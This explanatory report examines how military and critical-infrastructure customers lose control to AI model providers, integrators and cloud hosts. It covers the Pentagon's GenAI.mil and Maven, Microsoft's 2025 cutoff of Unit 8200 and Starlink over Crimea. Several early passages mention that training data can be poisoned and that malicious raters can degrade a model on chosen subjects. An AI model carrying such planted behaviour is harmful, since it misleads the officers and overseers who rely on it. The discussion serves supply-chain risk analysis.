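# How dependence on AI suppliers shifts power over military and critical systems

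## How AI suppliers gain control over the systems that use them

Armed forces and the operators of critical systems, such as power grids and telephone networks, increasingly rely on artificial intelligence built by private companies. One company collects text and images and trains a model on them. Another may connect that model to the customer's data, and a third may own the computers that run the system. This leaves the customer, even a state at war, with less control over the finished system than it would have over a truck or a radio.

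The United States shows how quickly this can happen. Its Department of Defense opened an AI platform, GenAI.mil, to its staff in December 2025. By the end of August 2026, more than 1.7 million of its more than 3 million staff had used it, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. Three commercial firms supplied the models.

A model provider is a company that trains an AI model and supplies it to others. An integrator combines models and a customer's data into one working system. Either can change what the system does, and so can many people earlier in the supply chain whom the customer never meets.

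### From raw text to the officer's screen

A hypothetical report assistant on a secret military network reads several thousand intelligence reports a day and drafts a ranked list of sites for a targeting officer to examine. Each step in building it has real counterparts.

The model provider's engineers begin by gathering web pages, books and computer code to train the model, and they decide which sources to keep. They hold most of the control at this stage, though anyone who can publish on the web has a little. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024), a critique of military uses of commercial AI, cites research on ways to get malicious examples into collections this large.

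Other people label data, which means marking examples with the answers a model should learn. For the report assistant, they might mark each of 5,000 old reports as urgent or not urgent. If the labelling guide tells them to mark every report of a truck near a bridge as urgent, the finished assistant will tend to rank such reports higher, and nobody will be able to find the reason in its code. So both the person who writes the guide and a labeller who ignores it have real influence over which reports the officer reads first.

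Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model outputs a probability for each word that might come next. The program computes a penalty, −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if p was 0.5 and about 4.6 if p was 0.01. The program then shifts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and moves on to more text. If the text often mentions a convoy near a border and then an attack, the weights come to favour that continuation, even though nobody wrote a rule that one means the other.

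Khlaaf and colleagues treat the training data as the real specification of an AI system. They argue that the hardware and training methods are familiar and widely shared, and that the training data is what distinguishes one model from another. Unlike the specification of a missile's guidance software, which an engineer can read, a language model's training data is too large for anyone to read.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to shape its behaviour. The labelled reports are used at this stage, as are ratings from people who compare the model's answers and mark the better one. Khlaaf and colleagues warn that careless or malicious raters could degrade a model, either generally or only on chosen subjects. The provider usually does the fine-tuning, but an integrator or the military can also do it, using military data. The buyer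 can also ask the supplier for particular behaviour. According to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, records from a freedom-of-information lawsuit show that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The request does not prove that such a tool was delivered, but it does show a customer trying to influence the stage where the supplier sets the model's behaviour.

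Whoever operates the computers that run an AI model can stop it, slow it down or load a different version. On the Pentagon's classified networks, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide computing environments for running models, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. If a network has no outside connection, the people who carry in and install updates have this power instead.

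The integrator connects the model to the stream of reports, decides which records it may search, and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model gets before the officer's request. The integrator may also add other controls. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* quotes a White House budget office memo that lists controls a vendor other than the model's developer might apply: "classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation and filters." Two systems with identical weights can therefore behave quite differently. An integrator can change the officer's list without any training by adding the sentence "rank sites near the border first" to the system prompt.

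The targeting officer at the far end can accept the list, reorder it or throw it away. Military users also build their own tools. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that a Pentagon task force built an agent (a program in which a model carries out a series of steps) with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. The task force's leader says the agent cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. The Army's chatbot for recruiters draws on a collection of approved Army guidance. In cases like these, users have considerable control because they choose the documents and the instructions. But the weights stay as the provider made them, and the targeting officer still chooses among sites that earlier steps ranked high.

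AI models are hard to trace back through their supply chains. According to The Vanguard USA, Pentagon contracting guidance of October 2026 acknowledges that what a contractor can disclose about a model depends on the contractor's place in the supply chain and relationship with the developer. Military engineering normally requires traceability, a documented record of every component from its source onwards. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models cannot meet this requirement because nobody can fully trace the data and labour that went into them.

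### Control over access and control over training

These points of influence come down to two kinds of control, and the difference matters for almost any remedy.

Control over access gives a provider power while the system is in use. The provider can end the service, rule out a task through its usage policy (the contract terms that say what a customer may not do with the model), or issue an update that replaces the version the customer tested. This power depends on a continuing tie between provider and customer, which may be a network connection, an enforceable contract, or just the customer's wish for the next version. On a sealed network, the tie is weak but seldom absent. The report assistant would keep running if its provider stopped supporting it, but it would gradually become outdated and nobody would repair it.

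A supplier that controls training can shape a model's behaviour before delivery, and that behaviour stays in the weights when technicians install them on a sealed network. For example, a model that learned in training to rank trucks near bridges too high will still do so without any outside connection. Cancelling the contract or winning a lawsuit does not remove the error.

An officer whose AI assistant refuses to rank a certain kind of site may not be able to tell whether a filter blocked the request or the provider trained the refusal into the model's weights. An administrator can remove a filter on the host's computers in an afternoon, but to get past a trained refusal, the military has to train the model further or use another one. Updates blur the distinction between control through access and control through training, because the supplier uses its access to deliver new training. A customer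 that automatically installs every new version gives its supplier a chance to change the weights each time.

Different people also hold the two kinds of control. Executives and lawyers decide whether to withdraw a service, and the customer notices at once when they do. Control through training is spread among engineers, labellers, raters and people who write web pages. Some of them never deal with the military, and the customer may not notice their influence for years, if ever.

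Customers can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the provider, so once the Pentagon holds a copy, the provider cannot switch it off. TechSpot reports that the military can inspect and modify such models, and quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, who claims that open models improve safety and security. He has a good case on the provider's control over access, but a much weaker one on its control over training, because inspecting billions of weights does not reveal which documents shaped them or for what purpose. A customer would also need the training data and a way to check it.

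Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that states may have to keep military AI entirely separate from commercial models. They admit that a military-only model would still make errors, and that an attacker who could watch its outputs might still extract information about its data. They base their argument on published attacks on AI models in general and did not test any military system. Their evidence establishes that the exposure exists, but not how often anyone exploits it.

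### Five pathways and six elements

The fullest list of ways a supplier can shape military decisions without command authority is in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026), which names five.

AI suppliers can gain control through policy injection, version drift and withdrawal leverage. Policy injection happens when the supplier writes restrictions into the service terms or the model's behaviour that limit what the military can do in practice. Version drift happens when the supplier updates the model or its safety filters. Even an improvement can change which errors the model makes and which requests it will process, so an officer who had learned the old model's weaknesses has to learn the new one's. Withdrawal leverage exists because the supplier can suspend, narrow, delay or reprice access. Once an institution has built its routines around one model, that possibility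 changes the bargaining even if the supplier never acts on it.

Audit asymmetry means that the supplier can see why an answer was missing or altered, but the customer cannot. The last pathway, normative drift through convenience, is the slowest. Officers and purchasing staff get used to what the dominant model does well and stop asking for what it does badly, until the institution's habits resemble the supplier's rules. Wei and Shu stress that none of this requires bad intent; ordinary commercial management is enough to produce it.

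Against these pathways they set decision sovereignty, a state's ability to keep authority over how AI-supported decisions are made. They divide it into six elements, each a thing the state should control:

- Policy: which kinds of output may inform which operational actions.
- Routing: which model, fallback or human reviewer gets which task.
- Version: when to upgrade a model, freeze it, replace it or go back to an earlier one.
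- Constraint: what the system refuses, when it passes a case upwards, and which uses are off limits.
- Audit: the logs, and the records of where an output came from.
- Action: final approval of a recommendation, above all where force may follow.

Governments often promise to keep a human in the loop, but this safeguard secures at most the sixth element on the list. The officer using the report assistant could personally approve every strike while a supplier decided which sites the assistant listed, which requests the model refused and when the model changed. Wei and Shu also point out that a person can be nominally in charge while somebody else sets the options.

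Their paper is conceptual. It does not measure any armed force's dependence or how long it takes to change suppliers, and it leaves such tests to future work. It also promotes their own design, the Energetic Paradigm, in which models are replaceable parts under state-owned software. They keep the design's inner workings secret, and Shu is affiliated with an institute of the same name. The categories may still be a good way to sort cases, but they do not show how common or serious each case is.

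None of the five pathways covers behaviour that someone introduced through the training data without the supplier's knowledge. Four mainly concern access or what the customer can see. The other, policy injection, involves training, but only for restrictions that the supplier chose. State-owned software around the model could catch some of this behaviour if its checks happened to cover it.

### The Pentagon's model providers

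All of this matters more because customers have only a handful of suppliers. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported that the Pentagon hired four in July 2025: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Fewer were in use on classified work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology official, later called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's Claude, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

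The department has since widened its choice of AI suppliers. On 31 August 2026 it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, which had offered only Google's Gemini. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). The War Department's press release of 1 May 2026, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists eight companies with agreements for classified networks. These agreements cover Impact Level 6, for information up to secret, and Impact Level 7, for highly restricted data (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026).

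| Company | GenAI.mil, 31 August 2026 | Classified networks, 1 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini for Government | Agreement |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Mil | Agreement |
| SpaceX, which now includes xAI | Grok for Government, under the name Starshield AI | Agreement |
| Nvidia | None | Agreement, for its open Nemotron models |
| Reflection | None | Agreement, before it had released any model |
| Microsoft | None | Agreement, including computing |
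| Amazon Web Services | None | Agreement, including computing |
| Oracle | None | Agreement, including computing |

The Pentagon has less choice of AI suppliers than the list of eight companies suggests. Three of the companies provide the computers as well as AI, and the press release names firms without saying which models they will supply. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked why the Pentagon had picked Reflection, a start-up that had yet to release a model publicly. Nvidia, another of the eight, is one of Reflection's backers. A Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times that some of the eight had active contracts in May while others had only agreed to sign one (*Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*, 2026). In September, Michael said soldiers were using ChatGPT and Grok in place of Claude on Maven, the military's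 main targeting and intelligence software.

Anthropic is missing from both lists because of its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 20 November 2026 Michael told CNBC that the department was using Claude "Not for sort of war activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), which leaves room for other uses.

### What a withdrawal costs

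How much power a supplier gets from the ability to leave depends on how long the customer needs to replace it. An invented example makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose a service is worth $2 million a day to a defence ministry, and converting software, data and training courses to a new supplier costs $40 million. If the old supplier stops without warning, the ministry loses

daily value × days to replace + conversion cost.

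If the replacement takes 180 days, the loss is 2 × 180 + 40, or $400 million. If it takes 10 days, the loss is 2 × 10 + 40, or $60 million. The model and the price of conversion are the same in both cases, so the entire $340 million difference comes from the extra 170 days of waiting. A ministry facing the slow replacement would do better to accept any demand that costs it less than $400 million, whether a higher price or a ban on some use, than to lose the service. This is called lock-in, which means that changing supplier costs so much that the customer stays.

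But the supplier also loses a customer, and with it, say, $100 million in profit. If the ministry faces the slow replacement, the supplier risks $100 million to inflict a $400 million loss, so the ministry has to take the threat seriously. With the fast replacement, the supplier would give up $100 million to cost the ministry $60 million, which puts the ministry in the better position to walk away. Bargaining power depends on both losses and on who can better bear them. A firm with thousands of other customers may barely notice losing one, while a ministry in the middle of a war may find that no sum of money makes up for a week without the service.

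A supplier can also lose much more than the value of its contract. Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, puts the four contracts of July 2025 at up to $200 million each. Anthropic estimates the cost of its exclusion from military work at billions in missed business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though no court has confirmed this. Still, a state that can frighten off a supplier's other customers has power over that supplier that an ordinary buyer lacks.

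One real figure can be compared with the invented numbers of days above. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on 27 February 2026. Vincent reports that on 10 September, 195 days later, Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models but said the Maven work had moved months earlier. Michael was a party to the dispute and had reason to make the move sound easy, but even by his account it took longer than in the slow case above.

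The Pentagon may have lost less than the slow case implies. Claude kept running during the changeover, and US forces used it in the Iran war after talks with Anthropic had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. The harm comes from days without any service, and a gradual handover can bring those close to zero. The value of a day's service also depends on the tool. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil, which the department uses largely for paperwork, could not build agents or read his inbox, and that he got far more done with Claude at home. Losing a tool like that for a month would be a nuisance, but losing the software that helps choose targets would be much more serious.

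The same calculation gives a rough estimate of what keeping a second supplier ready is worth. If readiness cuts the wait from 180 days to 10, it saves $340 million per withdrawal. At a 5% chance of withdrawal each year, that is worth $17 million a year. Having a second supplier ready also weakens the first supplier's bargaining position, even if neither side ends the contract, and the Pentagon seems to have understood this. Warren cites press reports that officials hoped the eight agreements of May would push Anthropic to drop its limits.

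## Suppliers that cut off their customers

In September 2025 Microsoft switched off some of the services it sold to Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence agency. *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*, a Ynetnews article relaying reporting by the Guardian, describes this as the first known case of an American technology company halting services to the Israeli military since the Gaza war began. Microsoft acted during the war, on its own interpretation of the contract, and the unit had stored some of its most sensitive material on Microsoft's servers. Israeli officials nevertheless claimed that the army had lost no capability, and they may have been close to right.

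### What Unit 8200 stored

Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, used to keep the recorded phone calls of tens of thousands of Palestinian suspects on its own servers. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to record almost everyone, which would have taken far more storage than the army had. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area in Azure, Microsoft's service for renting out storage and computing power. Engineers from both sides then worked together daily to build it. Microsoft says Nadella attended the meeting for ten minutes, and it denies that its leaders supported any such project.

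The magazine investigated with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, drawing on 11 unnamed Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked Microsoft documents. These sources said that Azure let the unit store the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, with a goal of "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. Dozens of army units buy cloud services from Microsoft, so Unit 8200's share of that total is unclear. Later Guardian reporting, which appears in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, put the archive of calls at up to 8,000 terabytes, which would be about 140 million hours at the same ratio.

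Intelligence officers could play back and analyse the calls. Three intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the army had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, and often used it as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it found an excuse in the archive. Others said the system had saved Israeli lives by catching people planning attacks.

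Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians through its products and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The army denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found a few weeks later. But Microsoft has never confirmed the claim about airstrikes, which rests on the unnamed sources.

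The customer had warning of the risk. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry noted that France and Germany required companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, and that such laws might lead to "orders to prevent or restrict services" to Israel. Some people in the unit disliked keeping secret material abroad, and one source said that moving the data to Microsoft cost much more than buying servers would have. Sariel went ahead, and by 2023 Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, while the unit's leaders hoped to increase the stored data tenfold.

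### How Microsoft came to act

In May, after protests by its employees, Microsoft (2025) had announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the same customer, the Israeli defence ministry, had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in clouds run by other companies.

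The Guardian published its findings on 6 August. On 15 August Microsoft opened a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. On 25 September, 50 days after the Guardian's report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit in the ministry.

Smith justified the cutoff by saying that Microsoft's terms of service prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft had written those terms, and it also decided what they meant and that the customer had broken them. In May, it had summarised the relevant rules as a ban on harming people or affecting them in ways that the law prohibits, without mentioning surveillance. A customer reading that summary would have had to guess which uses Microsoft would prohibit.

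Microsoft investigated without opening any of the customer's files, because it had promised its customers privacy. The investigators read Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence that the ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands and had also used AI services. This evidence supported "elements" of the Guardian's account. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get.

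This case partly reversed Wei and Shu's audit asymmetry, in which the supplier can see things the customer cannot. Unit 8200 knew exactly what it was storing, while Microsoft, at least officially, did not. A supplier in that position depends on leaks to enforce its usage policy. It will probably act against customers who attract reporters and whistleblowers, and leave alone others who do the same thing quietly.

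Some people at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary may have known more than headquarters did about how the unit used the company's systems. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the subsidiary's executives had heard that the unit was out of server space and that the files were audio, and that "you don't have to be a genius" to work out the rest. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that a later internal inquiry had looked into whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The subsidiary's general manager and several managers in its governance department left, and Microsoft France took over temporarily. Microsoft declined to comment on the report.

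Microsoft disabled only some subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services, and has not published a list of them. It also has not said what the AI services did with the calls, so the case is better evidence about storage than about AI. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Its final account of the affair, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, confirms that the company still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, Azure and AI services such as translation.

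### Why the unit lost so little

The unit had probably moved its data before Microsoft cut it off. The Guardian's sources said that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the newspaper's report, and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, alleges in a complaint to Ireland's data protection regulator that the transfer began one day after the Guardian published its report. That would be eight days before Microsoft opened its review and seven weeks before it announced the cut-off.

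The campaigners also accuse Microsoft of helping. Whistleblowers gave them screenshots that purport to show a large increase in the ministry's storage quotas, the limits on how much data an account can send or receive at once. A rough calculation shows why such limits would matter. Suppose the unit moved all 8,000 terabytes in one week:

8,000 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 604,800 seconds ≈ 106 billion bits per second.

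That is about as much as a hundred very fast home connections could carry in seven days at full speed. The real figure may be lower, since the exact amount and duration are not public. But a supplier that sets quotas on transfers has some control over how fast a customer can leave. The campaigners argue that Microsoft used this control to let the ministry move the evidence out of reach of European regulators, and began to investigate only afterward.

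Microsoft replied that customers own their data, that this customer chose to move it, and that the move "in no way impeded" its investigation. The claim about the investigation is plausible, since the investigators never meant to open the files, but it does not address the complaint about the regulators, who might have wanted to open them. In December 2025 the Irish regulator said it was still assessing the complaint, so the claim about quotas remains an allegation.

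*Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) relays claims that unnamed Israeli military officials made to the press. They said that the unit had expected the move and backed up its data, and that the army's operational capabilities were not damaged. The officials had a strong incentive to play down the loss, but the reported dates support them. In terms of the earlier withdrawal-cost example, the unit seems to have cut its days without the data to nearly zero, leaving only the cost of conversion. That cost may have been significant, because engineers had spent years fitting the system to Azure. Nobody has reported how long it took to get the analysis tools working elsewhere.

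Israel also had other suppliers. In 2021 it had awarded its government cloud contract, Nimbus, to Amazon and Google, which agreed to set up data centres in Israel so that foreign regulators could not reach the data. Globes also reports a belief that the contracts make it difficult for the two companies to cancel on their own, but it does not cite the contracts. It estimates that by May 2026 defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google.

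Microsoft still supplies the defence ministry, mostly with desktop software such as Windows and Office. Finance ministry officials had pressed the defence ministry to switch to Google's office programs, but it had delayed. Microsoft and the defence ministry reportedly want to renew their contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026. By contrast, an archive of several thousand terabytes of recordings apparently left Microsoft's servers within weeks of a newspaper article. Office software is harder to replace because everyone who uses it has to be retrained, whereas recordings can move to another company's servers unchanged.

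Microsoft stopped storing the archive on its own servers, but there is no sign that this ended the surveillance.

### Who could overrule the decision

Microsoft told Israeli officials of its finding late in the week before the public announcement, according to the Guardian's sources. Formal notice was therefore about a week at most, though the newspaper report had in effect given the unit seven weeks' warning. Microsoft let the ministry submit information to show that its use had complied with the terms, but Microsoft also decided whether it had. Covington worked for Microsoft and could not overrule it. The ministry might have sued for breach of contract, but a lawsuit would have been slow, and the customer had already moved its data.

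The Irish regulator is independent of Microsoft and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $11.3 billion on Microsoft's latest reported revenue of $281.7 billion. But the complaint before it is that Microsoft did too much for the Israeli military, and a customer who thinks Microsoft did too little cannot appeal to it.

Berger, a legal scholar who used to work for Israel's deputy state attorney, argues that such decisions can be a useful check on the state. He builds on Alan Rozenshtein's idea of technology companies as "surveillance intermediaries", which stand between a government and the information it wants and can resist by changing their products, lobbying or going to court. The usual example is Apple's refusal to unlock a murderer's iPhone for the FBI. Berger says Microsoft's role was different because it had supplied the infrastructure that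 made the surveillance possible and could therefore withdraw it. He doubts that anyone else would have stepped in. Unit 8200 had been heavily criticized for failing to foresee the Hamas attack of October 2023 and had a strong incentive to collect more intelligence, and courts in many democracies defer to the government on national security.

He is also uneasy about this power. He asks whether Microsoft, if it objects to surveillance as such, should also worry about an army that uses Excel or Windows for it, a question the company's decision leaves open. He warns that if cut-offs become common, security agencies may avoid private suppliers, particularly foreign ones. He suggests that American lawmakers consider whether their government should have a say.

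The events give further reason to doubt that the company can act as a check. Microsoft had found nothing wrong in May, and it changed its mind only after leaks and a newspaper investigation. Employees were protesting, and in July 60 investors holding $80 million in shares had asked it to review how it monitored misuse. A check that depends on leaks, press investigations and pressure from staff and investors will miss most cases. A supplier could also cut off a lawful programme because its staff disliked it.

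### Satellites over Crimea and Iran

The Microsoft case unfolded slowly. Ukraine supposedly lost service much faster off Crimea in 2022, when its sea drones were using Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Starlink is not an AI system, though SpaceX now also owns the maker of the Grok models. Gupta (2026) writes in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that the drones, loaded with explosives, were heading for Russian warships when they lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk had decided not to activate the service in that area, and Ukraine had no standing to make him.

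Gupta's article is an opinion piece that gives one side of a disputed story. The difference between turning off a working service and declining to extend one matters because, in the second case, the customer could in principle have found out that the service was unavailable before launching the attack. In Gupta's account, SpaceX did not turn off a working service, but the attack still failed because of one man's decision. Gupta describes no warning and no outside body that could have reviewed that decision.

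Unit 8200 could copy its recordings and take them elsewhere, but the drones' satellite connection existed only while the supplier provided it. An AI model that runs on its provider's computers is more like the connection. An army can keep the model's old answers, but it needs continued access to get new ones. A customer therefore may not be able to leave a hosted model as easily as Unit 8200 moved its archive, unless it already has another model running or holds a copy of the weights.

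A supplier may also cut off customers because its own government wants it to. In 2026 the American company Planet Labs announced that, at the White House's request, it would withhold satellite images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely. It would release images case by case, for example for "urgent, mission-critical requirements". A customer who wanted the images back would have needed to persuade Washington, which a newspaper or a foreign ministry has little hope of doing. Gupta argues that this kind of dependence is normal for "middle powers", states with military ambitions but without their own chips, models and clouds. Microsoft attributed its cut-off of Unit 8200 to its own terms, and nothing suggests that Washington asked for it, but the unit would have been just as dependent if Washington had.

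Gupta also warns of a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier quietly slows or degrades its service and then denies it. She cites no case of this, and her illustration, a delay of 200 milliseconds in targeting, is not very convincing for systems whose output an officer spends minutes reading. A small loss of accuracy is more worrying, because the customer might blame the data or its own staff.

No treaty requires a supplier to stay neutral between two warring customers or to give notice before it stops serving one of them. Gupta wants contracts to forbid suppliers from withdrawing unilaterally during an active conflict and to require them to disclose material changes in a model's capability or accuracy. The disclosure requirement seems easy to defend. But the ban on withdrawal would also have protected Unit 8200, which was fighting a war when Microsoft cut it off. The archive of calls would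 have stayed on Microsoft's servers until the fighting ended, whatever Microsoft had learned about it.

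## Palantir and the Maven Smart System

Unit 8200 could leave Microsoft within weeks because recordings play the same on any company's servers. An army would find it much harder to leave the software that connects its records. The US military's main software for this is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, a data analysis company that started in the early 2000s and received early funding from the CIA's investment arm.

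Palantir is an integrator. Its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in an October 2026 interview that the company works out how to deploy other firms' AI models safely and does not make its own (CBS News' *Transcript* (2026)). That year the Pentagon removed one of those models, Anthropic's Claude, from Maven while moving to give Palantir's platform a lasting place in the defence budget.

### From sensor data to a proposed target

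Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, which draws on Palantir's public demonstrations. These sources include satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) points out that some of the data comes from commercial data brokers and the open web.

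Computer vision programs, trained on millions of labelled images, then search the pictures for military objects. On the operator's screen, yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces or places the military must not strike. The platform puts all this on a digital map of the battlefield.

Maven's users first organise satellite and drone imagery in the platform, and the data then goes to a language model for tasks such as identifying potential targets, according to sources cited in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of a BBC report. Officials often used the technology to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It sat "on top" of existing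 software and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

Finally, a tool called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes a weapons platform, such as an aircraft, and a munition for each target. Palantir says that people select and approve the targets.

A single proposed strike relies on technology from several owners. The military supplies the sensors and decides whether to strike. Palantir supplies the platform that connects the parts. The language models come from other firms, and the system runs on Amazon's cloud, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

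### From drone footage to a budget line

Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google was the main industry partner until 2018, when it withdrew after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir soon took over the contract. Microsoft, Amazon and the computer vision company Clarifai also worked on the project after Google left.

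The contracts grew quickly. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or field (Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling from $480 million to $1.3 billion a year later. In July 2025 the Army signed a $10 billion enterprise agreement that merged 75 existing Palantir contracts. These sums are ceilings, the most the government may order, so they overstate what it has spent. Palantir's Pentagon contracts in 2025 totaled nearly $900 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump praises Palantir's 'war-fighting capabilities' after Anthropic comparison*.

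NATO bought a version of Maven in March 2025, and by March 2026 every US combatant command had the system. Tom's Hardware reports more than 20,000 active users, four times as many as in March 2024. That implies about 5,000 users then, but Sankar told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands". He may have counted everyone with an account.

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the Pentagon's multi-year spending plan, which gives it year-to-year protection that an experiment lacks. Feinberg's memo also moved oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, to the Pentagon's AI office, and made the Army responsible for future contracting, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir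 AI as core US military system*. The 2026 budget was the first with a separate line for AI and autonomy, worth $13.4 billion. Most of that is for drones, and only $1.2 billion is for all supporting software.

By September 2026 the military was using Maven for much more than targeting. Cameron Stanley, who runs the AI office, said that it now supported logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*). He also said that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military had used to analyse data (Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

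### What the military would have to rebuild

Palantir's data model, which it calls the Ontology, defines the things that records describe, such as vehicles, units and buildings, and links each record to one of them. If a drone films a truck at noon and a radio intercept places a transmitter at the same crossroads ten minutes later, an analyst can link both records to one vehicle, and everyone who opens that vehicle's entry sees both. If the military changed integrators, it could copy the video and the intercept unchanged. But the link between them is useful only in software with an equivalent definition of a vehicle, so engineers would have to translate the whole structure and check that the links still worked.

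Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, also thinks the value lies in the Ontology. In June 2026 he described it and a companion product, Foundry, as very valuable and durable, but said language models belong to a class of software that can be valuable or worthless (Asianet Newsable's *Alex Karp Touts Palantir's Maven System Citing American Successes In Iran War*). He was promoting his own company's products.

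Maven's interfaces to other systems also make it harder to replace. If eight separate systems each needed data from all 150 sources, engineers would have to maintain 1,200 connections, whereas a single platform needs 150. This is a good reason to adopt Maven, but it also means that a rival would have to build about 150 connections before it could show the same picture. Any of the systems that Maven replaced might have served as a fallback for at least part of the work.

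If replacing Maven meant retraining 20,000 users for three days each, the training would take 60,000 working days, or about 270 years of one person's work. Many commands have also built their own workflows, each of which would need rebuilding and testing.

Security approval also takes time. No AI company had Pentagon approval for classified work until Anthropic received it in late 2024. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that recertifying a substitute for Claude on classified networks could take 12 to 18 months, according to Circlo. An integrator's platform connects to far more of the network than one model does, so approving one would probably take at least as long.

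Toh and Mullins write that taxpayers paid for Maven's development, but that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military and its allies. The military keeps its sensors and trained staff. It can also grant security approval to another supplier, but the approval for Palantir's software does not carry over to a competitor's. Press reports on the contracts mostly give their maximum values and do not make clear who has the rights to the links between records or to the workflows that users have built. If the military has no right to export these in a form that other software can read, owning the original records will help it only a little.

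### Taking Claude out of Maven

On 27 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the department six months to stop using Claude because of the dispute with Anthropic. Five days later, Reuters reported that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with "Anthropic's Claude code". One of its sources said Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software (CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*). Reuters could not determine how long this would take.

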